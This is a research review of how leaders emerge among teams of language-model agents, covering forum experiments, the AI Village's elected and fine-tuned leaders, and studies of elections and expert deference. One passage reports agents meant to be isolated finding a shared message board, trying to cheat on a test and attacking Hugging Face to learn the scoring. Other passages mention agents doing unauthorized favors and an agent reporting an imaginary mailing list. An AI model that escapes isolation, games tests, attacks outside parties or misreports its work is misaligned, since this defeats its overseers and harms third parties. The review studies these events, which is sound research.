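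### Would another task or model produce more leaders?

The task clearly mattered in the forum runs. About one run in seven was a Borden run, so if leaders were equally likely on every task, all five would appear in Borden runs only about 6 times in 100,000. Borden agents may just have addressed each other by name more often, so this doesn't show that they obeyed more readily. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 149 were Borden runs, which would help distinguish these explanations.

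Scarce attempts can't be the whole explanation. The machine-learning task and a mathematical task in which agents filled in missing proofs also allowed one submission every two minutes. The proofs look especially easy to divide among teammates, yet none of the five leaders appeared in that task. The Borden task may be unusual in combining scarce attempts with steps so small that an agent can assign one in a single line of a post.

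In all of these tasks, an agent could work alone. Anthropic also had groups build an online fantasy game with a shared forum and shared code, where agents were less able to work alone. It found that coordination becomes much harder when agents depend on each other's work, as they do in large software projects. A coordinator would be more useful in such a project, so leaders may be more common there. But the baseline prompt told the agents to form teams and work together, which is a stronger push than anything in the forum instructions.

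How often one agent takes charge could depend on the model as much as on the task. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* compares assigned leads from three models of different strength. The weakest model's leads sent their workers 0.15 messages per task, and the strongest model's leads sent 2.0. Because these leads were assigned, the comparison can't show which agents would take charge without being given the role. It does suggest that a team using a stronger model would send more instructions even if it were no more likely to have a leader.

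Wang and colleagues also ran 40 forum teams with another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but don't report how many had leaders. That count would reveal little anyway, because at a rate of 0.7%, a set of 40 runs would have no leader about three times in four. The four Gemini agents in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* were also free to decide how to share the work, and they exchanged 229 messages before they won, but one team is too few to estimate a rate.

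Every agent in the 707 runs was also a copy of the same model with the same instructions, so none started out stronger than its teammates or with a different temperament. Either difference might make one agent more likely to take over, and the rate could be much higher in a mixed group like the AI Village. To find out, researchers could give the Borden task to a few hundred small teams, half of them mixed, and check whether agents follow each other's instructions as well as whether they give them.

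## Why does one agent lead and the others follow?

One agent probably leads because a small difference gives it an early advantage, which its own notes and the other agents' replies then increase. The difference can be in the agents' models, personas or knowledge, or in who posts first. The best causal evidence comes from an experiment that swapped agents' memories, but it measured personality and general behavior, not leadership.

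### Do different models take different roles?

Training gives each model habits, and a model that tends to hand out tasks will probably do so in many of the groups it joins. El Kandoussi looked for such habits in April 2026 by putting seven models in a group chat with a fictional project. He did 208 runs in 12 series, and in most series he changed one thing about the group or its instructions.

Two judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled all 13,786 messages, and a label counted only if both applied it. El Kandoussi compared the agents on five behaviors:

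- short replies without content, such as "Got it"
- comments on the conversation itself
- assigning a task to a named agent
- naming specific technologies
- agreeing with a named agent

The labels are fairly reliable. The two judges agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A person who labeled 609 of the messages agreed with Gemini at 0.73 on average, and at 0.80 on assigning tasks.

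The models in the mixed groups differed significantly on all five behaviors. Kimi K2, for example, wrote an unusually large number of comments on the conversation and empty replies. The "roles" are only styles of talking. The table shows how similar the agents' mixes of behavior were under different conditions.

| Group | Instructions | Average similarity (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | Own nickname and list of the others | 0.56 |
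| Mixed models | Own nickname only | 0.56 |
| Mixed models | List of the others only | 0.68 |
| Mixed models | None | 0.89 |
| Mixed models | Real model names instead of nicknames | 0.77 |
| Copies of one Llama model | Own nickname and list of the others | 0.85 |

Removing only one of the two lines from the instructions made no significant difference. With both removed, the models behaved almost alike, perhaps because they didn't treat the chat as a group of peers. Different models therefore don't settle into different roles in every setting.

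When the agents saw the models' real names, they all talked more about technology, assigned fewer tasks and agreed less often. No model became dominant, although names like "GPT-OSS 120B" and "GPT-OSS 20B" reveal a model's size and might have led the agents to defer to a bigger or better-known model.

El Kandoussi also included a retired DeepSeek model that could only post error notices. In the 21 baseline runs, the other agents reacted to its absence 13 times, and an agent redistributed the model's tasks in only three of those cases.

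The model can't fully explain which agent leads in longer runs either. Among the six agents that Masumori and colleagues observed, one based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 became the agent that others addressed most, while a second agent using the same model did not. Something else about the first agent, such as its history or contacts, must have mattered too.

### Personas and memories

A persona prompt can influence an agent more than the model's habits do, because the harness includes it in every call. In Riedl's guessing game, for instance, personas made the differences between agents last longer. But an agent also rereads its own memory file, and in an ordinary run it is hard to separate the file's effect from the persona's.

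In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) used swaps to separate the possible reasons one agent leads. They gave 50 agents written personas but no task, and let them post publicly, send private messages or open group workspaces. In one run, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. This agent scored very differently from the others on a set of personality tests.

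The researchers then gave copies of twenty ordinary agents the authoritarian agent's memories without changing their personas. In a second version, the copies kept their own memories but received the authoritarian agent's persona. Either change moved the copies' test results about 60% of the way toward the authoritarian agent's, with memories having a slightly larger effect. When the researchers swapped two agents' memories and recent conversations in a running world, each agent behaved like the other from its next turn on.

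This is good evidence that an agent's notes can change its behavior even if its persona stays the same. But an authoritarian agent writes authoritarian notes, so the memory swap probably carried some of that persona with it. All twenty pairs also used the same extreme donor and the same model.

Alisch and colleagues ran the original world ten times from the same starting point. Each time, most agents stopped talking to each other and a few pairs kept up regular contact. Pairs that recurred in at least four runs were 1.9 times as common as the agents' general sociability would predict.

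Similarity in personality explained little about which pairs of agents stayed in touch. Pairs whose emotional tone was similar and unusually strong during their first two hours of contact were 24% more likely than average to stay in touch. Early contact may therefore matter more than the agents' assigned personalities. The effect did not appear in ten worlds that used Llama 4 Scout, so it may not apply to every model.

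### How can identical copies drift apart?

Identical copies of a model have trouble coordinating because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Theory of Scene* with two copies that had to collect eight balls within ten steps. The copies chose simultaneously and couldn't exchange messages. If both chose the same ball, neither got it.

With the model's randomness turned off, the copies never finished the task. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the names didn't determine which agent should take which balls. Both agents went for the most obvious ball, collided, changed plans in the same way and collided again.

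Randomness solves only part of the problem. If *N* copies choose independently among *K* targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*).

For two agents and eight balls, this is 87.5%. For five agents, it is only about 21%.

In Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, agents succeeded 99.6% of the time when each worked out how to divide the whole task and then used its label to find its own part, compared with 71.1% when they tried to predict each other's choices. So one label per agent is enough for two copies to take different parts, as long as both connect their labels to the same division of the work.

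In a shared chat, one agent may come to lead because it posts a plan first. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, four copies of one model began a game without assigned roles. Ten minutes in, janesick proposed a division of labor, and within a minute auratian answered with a different one. A third agent, gyldenia, replied "Copy that!", and the four soon had separate jobs. Gyldenia looked for food and beds, bulicame mined diamonds, janesick made iron tools and auratian prepared a portal.

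Once an agent has coordinated the others, it is more likely to do so again. Its prompt now contains its own plan and the results its teammates have reported, so another assignment is a natural thing to write. The teammates' prompts contain an order they have already accepted. This would explain why agent\_2 on the Borden task kept coordinating for hours after its first post, although it started as an exact copy of the others.

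But copies don't always divide the work. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) compared pairs of agents with and without the roles of Planner and Executor. Without the roles, both agents mostly computed the same quantities. One model scored 0.82 without roles and 0.12 with them on a measure of how far the division of labor had collapsed in the first cycle of work.

More time may help agents settle into different roles. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), agents developed stable specialties over repeated rounds even when they started with equal skills, though the software's built-in social mechanisms contributed to the coordination. Agents with complementary skills specialized faster.

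The best-known study of drift among identical agents is a University of Tokyo simulation, *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*. Its ten copies of Llama 2 started out differing only in their names and positions on a grid. In each of 100 steps, each agent sent messages to its neighbors, summarized its situation, and moved or stayed put.

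Before and after the simulation, the researchers gave the agents a Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 personality types. Nine of the ten agents started with the same type. By the end, the agents showed five types, and three agents were "commanders", a type people associate with planning and leadership. The researchers suggest that the agents may have taken on leader-like and follower-like roles.

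The evidence for that interpretation is weak. The commander type was also the most common when the researchers prevented the agents from exchanging messages, so it can't depend on having other agents to command. Many scores started close to the 50% line between two types, so a few changed answers could produce a new label. The test also doesn't record whether one agent followed another.

The simulation shows that communication makes copies more varied, since more types appeared when messages could get through. Habits also spread locally. In the first step, agent 0 used the hashtag "#cooperation", and its neighbor agent 1 picked it up. Agent 8 adopted it later when it joined them.

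### Knowledge, access and scarce turns

An agent that knows something useful has a good reason to tell others what to do. In the Minecraft run, auratian drowned while carrying the twelve items the team needed to open the final portal. Janesick and auratian sent bulicame the items' exact location and the time they would disappear, and bulicame recovered all twelve with two and a half minutes left. Much later, auratian discovered that crystals were healing the dragon, and the team spent the next four hours and forty minutes destroying them.

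Influence in this team moved to whichever agent had the relevant information, so unequal knowledge can produce leadership without a permanent leader. But knowledge isn't always enough, as on the Borden task, where agent\_4 made the breakthrough and agent\_2 turned it into a plan.

Unequal time and access should matter because an agent must be able to act before it can lead. Connection errors limited Kimi K2 to 8.2% of the messages in El Kandoussi's baseline groups, about half its expected share. In the AI Village, o3 became the team's relay when only o3 could see its own spreadsheets. Both cases arose by accident. A better test would be to slow down one copy in a group of identical agents, or to give one copy a tool the others lack.

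A scarce resource gives a team another reason to have a coordinator, since a coordinator can stop teammates from wasting turns on duplicates. But scarcity alone doesn't produce coordination. Wang and colleagues found that most Borden teams reserved answers in advance, while at most 20% of teams did so on the machine-learning task, which had the same two-minute limit.

A group that clearly needs a coordinator may still not get one. *When Agents Coordinate* describes an invoicing job with eight dependent steps. Teams of two or four succeeded in nine of ten runs, because one agent handled both sides of the step where errors arose. With eight agents, each agent had a single step, none took responsibility for making two of the steps fit together, and all ten runs failed.

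### Why do the others go along?

An agent might obey a teammate because companies train models to carry out requests, and a teammate's message reaches the agent as text in its prompt, much as a user's request would. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that agents did each other unauthorized favors in 58.8% of runs on one benchmark, although they had no shared reward and were not told to help.

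That fits the explanation but doesn't show that training is the cause. A direct test would compare teams built from the same model before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

This habit doesn't guarantee followers for every agent that gives orders. *When Agents Coordinate* found that naming one agent the coordinator didn't make the team's messages concentrate on it. In the AI Village, o4-mini started coordinating but had no recorded followers.

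The content of the order probably matters. Taking a place in agent\_2's queue required less effort than devising a new experiment, and it led to results that everyone could check. These are good reasons for a teammate to follow, whatever its training.

Agents can also check claims before acting on them. One second after burning to death, Janesick once reported returning with twelve units of blaze powder, and Gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. The AI Village agents spent days looking for o3's imaginary mailing list. The Minecraft agents had the advantage of knowing where the server recorded the game.

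An agent can also refuse by not replying, which is harder to spot in a transcript than an open refusal like auratian's rival plan. In Alisch and colleagues' world, an ordinary pair in contact had a 57% chance of falling silent in the next hour, and silent pairs rarely resumed contact. The agents had no common task, so they lost little by ignoring each other. A would-be leader in such a world would struggle to keep other agents' attention.

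Slow replies can have a similar effect to refusals, because an order may be out of date by the time a willing teammate answers it. In Wang and colleagues' DeepSeek teams, a post that referred to an earlier one typically came 48 minutes after it, nearly four times the gap in the Qwen teams.

### Are they replaying scripts of human teamwork?

The main rival explanation is that when one agent assigns tasks and its teammates answer "ACK", they are continuing a familiar kind of text from their training rather than responding to the problem in front of them.

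Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that agents in an experiment on shared conventions could have been reproducing published results. In the experiment, pairs of agents chose between labels, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't, and whole populations came to use the same label. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that all the agents would converge.

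Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the experiment, argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that knowing the game doesn't explain what happened. They report that every model they asked believed it was playing against one partner. If each pair had repeated its first success, different pairs would have become stuck on different labels. Small groups of agents that always used another label could also overturn an established convention, which could not happen if the agents were following a memorized ending.

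The reply is convincing about the group's outcome, which depended on which agents met each other. It doesn't show that the agents' individual actions were new, and they probably weren't. The same distinction applies to leadership, since an agent may have learned how to write a task list from human examples and still post one only when the team needs it.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents take these roles by following a script. In El Kandoussi's chats, where no agent could do any work, Llama 4 Maverick told a teammate to "finalize the Stripe integration by Thursday". The Tokyo agents lived on an empty grid without a task, but by step 100 agent 0's notes described an alliance hunting for hidden treasure, with regular check-ins and rotating leadership. In both cases, the agents seem to be following a script. But Wang and colleagues gave their teams the same forum instructions on every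 task, and a dominant instructor appeared only on the Borden task. If agents followed a script regardless of the situation, leaders should have appeared on other tasks too.

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game or controlling the model's training data. Both are difficult, and disguising a known game with strange symbols probably wouldn't stop a model from recognizing it.

A more practical experiment would leave the script available and vary only whether following it helps. Researchers could give identical teams the same task description and forum, but make duplicate attempts use up a turn in only half of the runs. The agents would have to discover this penalty from their results, because mentioning it could itself prompt a script. If agents respond to the situation, leaders should appear mainly in the runs with the penalty. Researchers could also remove the penalty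 halfway through a run. Agents that kept assigning turns long after that would be following a script.

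## Does leadership last from one day to the next?

Leadership among AI agents has mostly ended with the run or goal in which it began. In the cases with a clear start and end, agents led for between a few hours and a working week. Agent\_2 led the Borden team for five hours and Ada commanded the Minecraft colony, each within a single run, so neither had to resume its role after a break. The AI Village is a better test of whether leadership lasts, because its agents stop at the end of each day's session and resume on the next working day.

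### What carries a role across a break?

After a break, an agent resumes a role only if its prompt mentions the role or if the agent looks it up. The role can be stored in the leader's own memory file. In June 2026, an agent called Fine-Tuned Leader ran a team in the Village for five days. Its memory file, which appears in AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader*, describes the agent as "Permanent leader of #best", the chat room for the most capable models, and records that nobody had called a vote to replace it. An agent that reads this at the start of a session has good reason to keep assigning work. Kozobarich quotes DeepSeek-V3.2, another Village agent, on the influence of such notes: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it."

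A leader also needs followers who still expect orders from it, and their notes can preserve that expectation. In November 2026 the Village's agents were compiling a census of AI agents around the world. AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6*, a profile of one of the Village's agents, includes its memory file from Friday, November 20. Next to the goal, the file lists "Lead: Fable 5.2", meaning Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi's last work session that day was titled "Monday census standby; await Fable 5.2 assignment". So Kimi would probably have started the next week waiting for orders even if Fable 5.2 had forgotten it was in charge. The profile doesn't explain how Fable 5.2 became lead, so this may not be emergent leadership.

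Notes can also preserve a bad reputation. In one Village game, each agent secretly rolled a virtual die every day to find out whether it was a saboteur, and the group could vote out anyone it suspected. Kozobarich recounts that the agents voted out a teammate called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day an organizer confirmed that the failure was real, but the agents let their vote stand, and one wrote in its memory file that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". An agent described that way in its teammates' files would probably struggle to lead them later.

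Shared documents are less dependable than memory files because agents have to remember to open them. The Village's agents write onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them, and they list lessons that they later have to relearn. They can search the Village's history, but Kozobarich found that its contents seldom become part of how they work. A role that exists only in a shared document is therefore likely to lapse.

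Standing instructions are the safest place to record who leads, because the harness includes them in every prompt. Sage writes these instructions, so it has more power than any agent to keep a leader in place.

### What ends it?

Sage also has the most power to end an agent's leadership, because it changes both the work and the team. A new goal often comes with a new division of the agents into chat rooms, and leading one project doesn't entitle an agent to lead the next.

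The rotating leadership that the agents set up in June 2025 may have ended this way. Their next goal was the merchandise contest, which gave a shared leader little to do. AI Digest's summaries of the next 14 goals don't mention the arrangement again, but each is only a sentence long, so the rotation could easily have continued without being mentioned.

Replacing a model can remove either the leader or the followers who were used to it. In its first eight weeks, the Village had four agents at a time, and Sage replaced an agent five times. By May 23, 2025, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained from the original four. A newcomer has written no notes about who leads, and a departing leader's notes help the group only if someone passes them on.

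An agent can also run out of money or computing time while its team is still working. When it shortens its memory file to save space, it may leave out who was in charge. It is unclear how often agents lose a role this way, because the Village's published accounts describe what agents remembered more often than what they forgot.

### The Village's elected leader

In January 2026 Sage told the agents to elect a leader, who would choose that week's goal. After GPT-5's ballot failed to appear, they voted in the chat using approval voting, which lets each voter support several candidates. According to the model-written summary in AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each. DeepSeek then won a runoff by seven votes to one.

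DeepSeek was elected leader on a Monday and chose to make an interactive fiction game, a story in which the player decides what happens next. The team started at once. On Tuesday the agents' standing instructions still said to elect a leader, so they could have held another election. But GPT-5.1 ruled that DeepSeek's term lasted a week, so DeepSeek stayed leader that day and the team went back to the game.

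DeepSeek chose the projects and gave the final approval, but other agents did much of the coordination in between. Claude Opus 4.5 guided each round of repairs through testing, and Gemini 3 Pro built the testing tools. The repairs took four rounds. The first restored a missing scene but created links that led nowhere, the second fixed the links but broke the endings, and the third fixed the endings but included leftover development files. DeepSeek declared the game finished about half an hour before the deadline.

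On Friday the agents voted again. DeepSeek won 9–0, and even its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, voted for it. DeepSeek then chose a new goal, a knowledge base about the Village, and the team put together 40 entries in a day. The finished archive never left DeepSeek's computer. The other agents couldn't connect to that machine, and when DeepSeek tried to post the archive in twelve pieces, the chat cut off the first one.

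The office lasted beyond its first goal, but only by a day. The change from a three-way tie to a unanimous vote within the same week suggests that holding the office helped DeepSeek keep it. By Friday the agents had spent four days working on DeepSeek's project, and their memory files probably listed it as leader. The vote is weaker evidence that DeepSeek had led well, because Village agents tend to agree with each other and re-electing the incumbent avoided another tie.

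There is little sign that the office lasted beyond that. The profile in AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, which covers DeepSeek's time in the Village up to November 2026, mentions neither the election nor any later term. It calls DeepSeek a "village courier" for splitting archives into chat messages, apparently including the one from the knowledge base. By November other agents were giving DeepSeek instructions. During the census, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 asked it to stop posting status updates, and it posted eight more after the second request.

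A model also wrote the profile, and it may have omitted the election only because it rated other events as more interesting. DeepSeek still coordinated at times. AI Digest's *Finetune your leader!* (2026) describes it organizing a Village-wide rollout of its project-tracking methods in May. It relied on other agents to carry out the work because its own command line was broken. But the account does not connect this effort with the election four months earlier.

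### A leader the agents trained themselves

While DeepSeek was busy with its rollout, four agents in the other chat room (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6) were working on a request from Sage to fine-tune a leader. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the behavior they wanted. In AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, the staff say they were surprised by how little the agents asked of this leader. GPT-5.5 proposed a manager that would delegate tasks but have no larger vision of its own, and Opus 4.7 suggested training a very small model.

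Their first training set had only 35 examples. Opus 4.7 invented ten of them, and the rest came from old chats that Kimi had picked as examples of good leadership. The resulting leaders couldn't operate the Village's software. According to AI Digest's *[Temporary] Fine-tuned Leader*, the first said nothing for eight minutes before the staff shut it down. A later version sent the staff the same confused message eight times in three minutes.

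The staff then told the agents to use a more capable model, Kimi K2.6 itself. The agents prompted Kimi to act as the leader they wanted and trained a copy of it on 22 of the responses. By then Claude Opus 4.8 had joined the team. The team tested the finished version and voted unanimously to keep it. When Sage put the new model into the Village, it first got stuck watching a live broadcast of its own screen. After closing the page, it proposed building a toolkit for coordinating agents and gave each teammate a part to write.

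On June 1 Sage replaced this temporary leader with a new agent, Fine-Tuned Leader, and arranged a handover. AI Digest's *Follow your leader!* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which included a command for reading the temporary leader's latest memory. The memory on the temporary leader's profile opens with the agent's plan for rewriting its notes, where it mentions that the previous version broke off mid-sentence.

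Fine-Tuned Leader nevertheless reported correctly that the toolkit had passed 41 tests, and within minutes it gave every teammate a job on a new project, a dashboard of Village activity called Village Pulse. The memory file may have made this smooth start possible, but the team had also briefed the new leader on the toolkit and asked it to lead. It could have learned enough about the earlier work from either the file or the briefing.

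Fine-Tuned Leader was an assigned leader, since Sage put it in charge and told the others to follow its instructions. By AI Digest's count, they carried out 99% of the 111 requests it made of them. Kimi, by comparison, carried out 82% of the 148 requests that AI Digest counts from all other agents during its time in the Village. Fine-Tuned Leader itself carried out only a third of the 12 requests that teammates made of it. AI Digest doesn't explain how it made these counts.

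A software fix took the leader offline on Wednesday, and on Friday it ran out of credits for about an hour. The other agents kept working both times, and they merged eight sets of code changes during Friday's absence. When the leader returned, it issued four more rounds of assignments, and the team took them up.

The leader usually gave each agent a named task with clear conditions for finishing it. This probably helped here, because the agents could act on their last assignment without asking for another. Some agents still depended on the leader. After finishing a task, Gemini 3.5 Flash often spent several turns searching the chat for new instructions when it could have found something useful to do.

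The teammates could have replaced the leader at any time by a unanimous vote, but none of them called a vote. AI Village suggests that the leader's constant orders not to pause left them no time to consider whether they wanted to keep it, and that their tendency toward consensus also protected it. Because the vote had to be unanimous, one contented follower out of four was enough to keep the leader in place. The staff warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single run about what the agents wanted.

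The leader ended Friday's session with "see you Day 431", but Day 431 was a Saturday, when the Village doesn't run. On Monday the "permanent" leader left the Village. Its four followers had taken its orders for a week, but they didn't choose a new leader when they organized the event in San Francisco later that month.

### Coordinators on a message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to share a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. The agents were mainly looking for a way to cheat on a test, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

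Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how one coordinator took over from another. About ten hours after an agent called PHASEONE10841 founded the board, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes. The founder sent them and decided the newcomer could take over the research.

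This successor, PHASEONE[big], later directed work by hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, whereas an even split among hundreds of agents would give each well under 1%. Agent\_2's instruction share was higher, at 55%, but it had only four teammates.

Agents often passed parts of their assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from the successor, directly or through other agents. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

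On July 11 an agent called JAN183411 made a breakthrough in the attack and soon became one of its main coordinators, while the successor sent only some of the assignments.

Early the next morning, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all those the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that something outside the agents ended these runs, since a spent budget would not explain why so many stopped at once. Activity on the attack then fell sharply. But many ordinary members of the board had stopped too, and the attack had produced little of use for the test, so the fall doesn't show how much the group depended on its leaders.

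Some of the board's customs outlasted its coordinators. After the study period, another group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first group's practice of signing messages to prove who sent them.

The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they warn that the agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. Tomer Simon of Microsoft Security, working from published accounts, calls the structure an emergent hierarchy in *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), by which he means temporary delegation that others accepted, "not a stable rank". That reading fits the record well. The successor gained its position through a handover and kept it by finding work for others, but it had no formal role that would have outlasted its run.

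### Can successors keep leadership alive?

*Emergent Leadership and Frame Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems (Claude Opus 4.6)*, a self-published post, makes a much broader claim about succession. It reports that in more than 1,000 simulated social games with one model, "leadership frames" survived individual leaders through successor agents. The post doesn't define a frame, but the term presumably means a shared understanding of who should lead and why. It lists five brief findings and links to a longer paper, but doesn't give the rules of the games or how often a successor took over.

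Two of the other findings are given as percentages without counts. Leadership reportedly collapsed in 95% of cases when consistency was violated and in 10% after a factual error, and groups with three-part governance were stable 87.5% of the time. Since 87.5% is seven-eighths, that figure could come from as few as eight games. The total of 1,000 therefore doesn't show how well the data support any one finding.

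A frame could also survive without leadership surviving. If a new agent repeats an old leader's slogans, the frame has survived, but the new agent leads only if the others carry out its instructions. Copies of one model may also use the same slogans without having learned them from each other. To rule this out, a study would need to compare successors that had read the first leader's messages with successors that had not.

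The message board is better evidence that one agent can take over from another, because its records include the request for notes, the founder's answer and the assignments that followed. But the successor had the same task as the founder and a larger budget, so it might have become a coordinator without inheriting anything.

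## Is the leader the most capable agent or the most talkative one?

Nobody has settled this yet. Agents that write more gain influence over a group, and the most capable agent often fails to get its way even when the others know it is the most capable. Nearly all the evidence concerns influence over a shared answer, so it is still unclear whether agents carry out a talkative teammate's instructions more readily than a quiet one's.

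To tell whether a group's leader is its most capable agent, researchers need a measure of ability that doesn't come from the group's own work. If a team does well, its leader will look capable even if a teammate had all the good ideas. Researchers can avoid this by having every member do the task alone, before or after the group works together. On the Borden task, agents didn't favor whichever teammate was ahead, but they were all copies of one model, so being ahead may have been mostly luck.

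The question comes from research on people. According to the "babble hypothesis", the amount a person talks determines who becomes leader, regardless of the quality of the talk. In *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (2020), MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues found that speaking time predicted who emerged as leader even after they accounted for intelligence, personality and gender. They studied more than 30 groups, according to The Ladders. The World Economic Forum's *People who speak more are more likely to be considered leaders* (2021) reports that the participants were university students working together on a task, and that men received about one more vote than women on average. But MacLaren told PsyPost (2021) that speaking time might matter only because it goes along with other behavior, such as interrupting or body language.

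### Do groups elect their best member?

In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Parisi and colleagues (2025) held elections in which a group earned more if it chose its best member. They recruited 748 people online and put them in 187 groups of four, each with two men. The groups had to imagine being stranded at sea.

1. Each person looked at pairs of items, such as a map and a radio, and chose the one more useful for survival.
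2. The group discussed its choices in a chat.
3. Each person rated from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to lead. The two with the highest ratings became the candidates.
4. The members ranked one another, and these rankings decided the winner.
5. Everyone answered five new questions alone. The winner's score helped set the whole group's bonus.

Everyone answered the final questions, so the researchers could tell afterwards who would have been the best choice. Members of 88 groups saw each other's names, avatars and pronouns, while members of the other 99 saw only aliases such as "Bear".

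With names visible, the elected leader scored 14.5% below the group's best member on average. About a third of this shortfall came from groups whose best member hadn't become a candidate, and the rest from groups that passed over their best candidate. With aliases, the shortfall was smaller, at 10.7%, mainly because groups chose better among the candidates.

Gender influenced the vote. Men won 57 of the 88 elections with visible names, although they did no better on the task than the others. With aliases, they won 54 of 99, close to an even split. In the groups with visible names, men also rated their willingness to lead higher, at 6.7 on average compared with 5.5 for everyone else.

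Unlike the people in the human groups, the model agents never talked to each other. Each agent played one of the participants, using that person's background details, and read the chat that the human group had written. It then rated its wish to lead, ranked the other members and answered the final questions itself. A further version left out the background details.

| Group | Shortfall with names | Shortfall with aliases | Shortfall without background details | Same winner as the human group (with names) |
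|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.5% | 10.7% | n/a | n/a |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.0% | 9.5% | 10.3% | 46.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.0% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 28.4% |

An agent group choosing at random would pick the same winner as the human group 25% of the time. Gemini and GPT agreed with people far more often than that, while Claude hardly did. Qian and colleagues conclude that Gemini and GPT reproduce human biases, while Claude compensates for them and elects better leaders.

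Claude's 2% shortfall is less impressive than it looks, because it was hard to choose a bad leader. Nearly all the Claude agents got about three of the five final questions right, and two or more tied for best in at least 82 of the 88 Claude groups with names, compared with at least 32 of the 88 human groups. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that a randomly chosen leader would fall about 5% short in a Claude group and about 20% short in a human one. Both kinds of group did better than random choice, but their shortfalls aren't directly comparable.

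The task was also odd because the agents judged one another by a discussion that people had written, but each agent's score depended on its own answers. Even a perfect reader of the discussion might not have been able to identify the best agent.

Across all conditions combined, groups chose their best member over half the time when that member was a man, but only around 40% of the time otherwise. Neither these figures nor the shortfalls show how often each kind of group chose its best member.

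Seeming confident may have helped candidates. In a sample prompt that Qian and colleagues published, an agent ranks a teammate called Jon first for being the "most decisive and confident", and also ranks Jon first for accuracy. But the instructions had suggested favoring someone who seemed "more capable or persuasive", which may have influenced the agent's ranking. The researchers suspect that a confident writing style also explains why Claude groups elected agents playing men in 72 of 99 elections with aliases. Part of the reason, though, is that in 25 of those groups both candidates were agents playing men, who had rated themselves more willing to lead.

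None of this tests the babble hypothesis, since the researchers didn't compare the votes with how much each person had written.

### Do agents listen to an expert they know about?

An election shows whether a group can recognize its best member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, also tested whether agents listen to that member once they know who it is. Their teams had four agents with no assigned roles. Each agent answered alone, then the team held four rounds of discussion and chose its answer by majority vote.

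In three exercises borrowed from psychology, the researchers assigned the expertise. One exercise asks a team to imagine it has crash-landed on the moon and rank 15 items by usefulness, and one agent's prompt contained NASA's reasoning about each item. In some teams, the researchers also named the expert and told everyone to start from its complete ranking, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid averaging.

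The table shows each ranking's error, which is the total number of places by which its items are out of position. Lower is better.

| Exercise | Expert alone | Team of four experts | Team with one unnamed expert | Team with one named expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

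The teams did worse than one expert alone when three members knew less than the fourth. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion by itself didn't cause the loss. Naming the expert made a clear difference only in the student election exercise, so finding the expert wasn't these teams' main problem either.

Pappu and colleagues attribute the gap between teams and their experts to compromise. In one team doing the moon exercise, the expert said a portable heater should stay low on the list because spacesuits already control temperature. A teammate called the points valid but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place. The researchers had Gemini 3.0 Pro label such moves in 30 conversations per exercise. In the moon exercise, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert (a correlation of 0.55), while teams whose members deferred to the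 expert more stayed closer (a correlation of −0.44 between deference and the gap). Teams also did worse when the expert gave way. The student election exercise showed the same pattern, but the results for the sea exercise weren't statistically significant.

These are correlations, so they don't prove that compromise caused the losses, but two other results fit that explanation. Teams of eight fell further behind their expert than teams of two or four, as expected if each extra opinion pulls the answer further from the expert's. When the researchers told one member to sabotage the ranking, the team's result was hardly worse, which suggests that teams dilute bad advice as well as good. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages them to compromise, but they didn't test models without that training.

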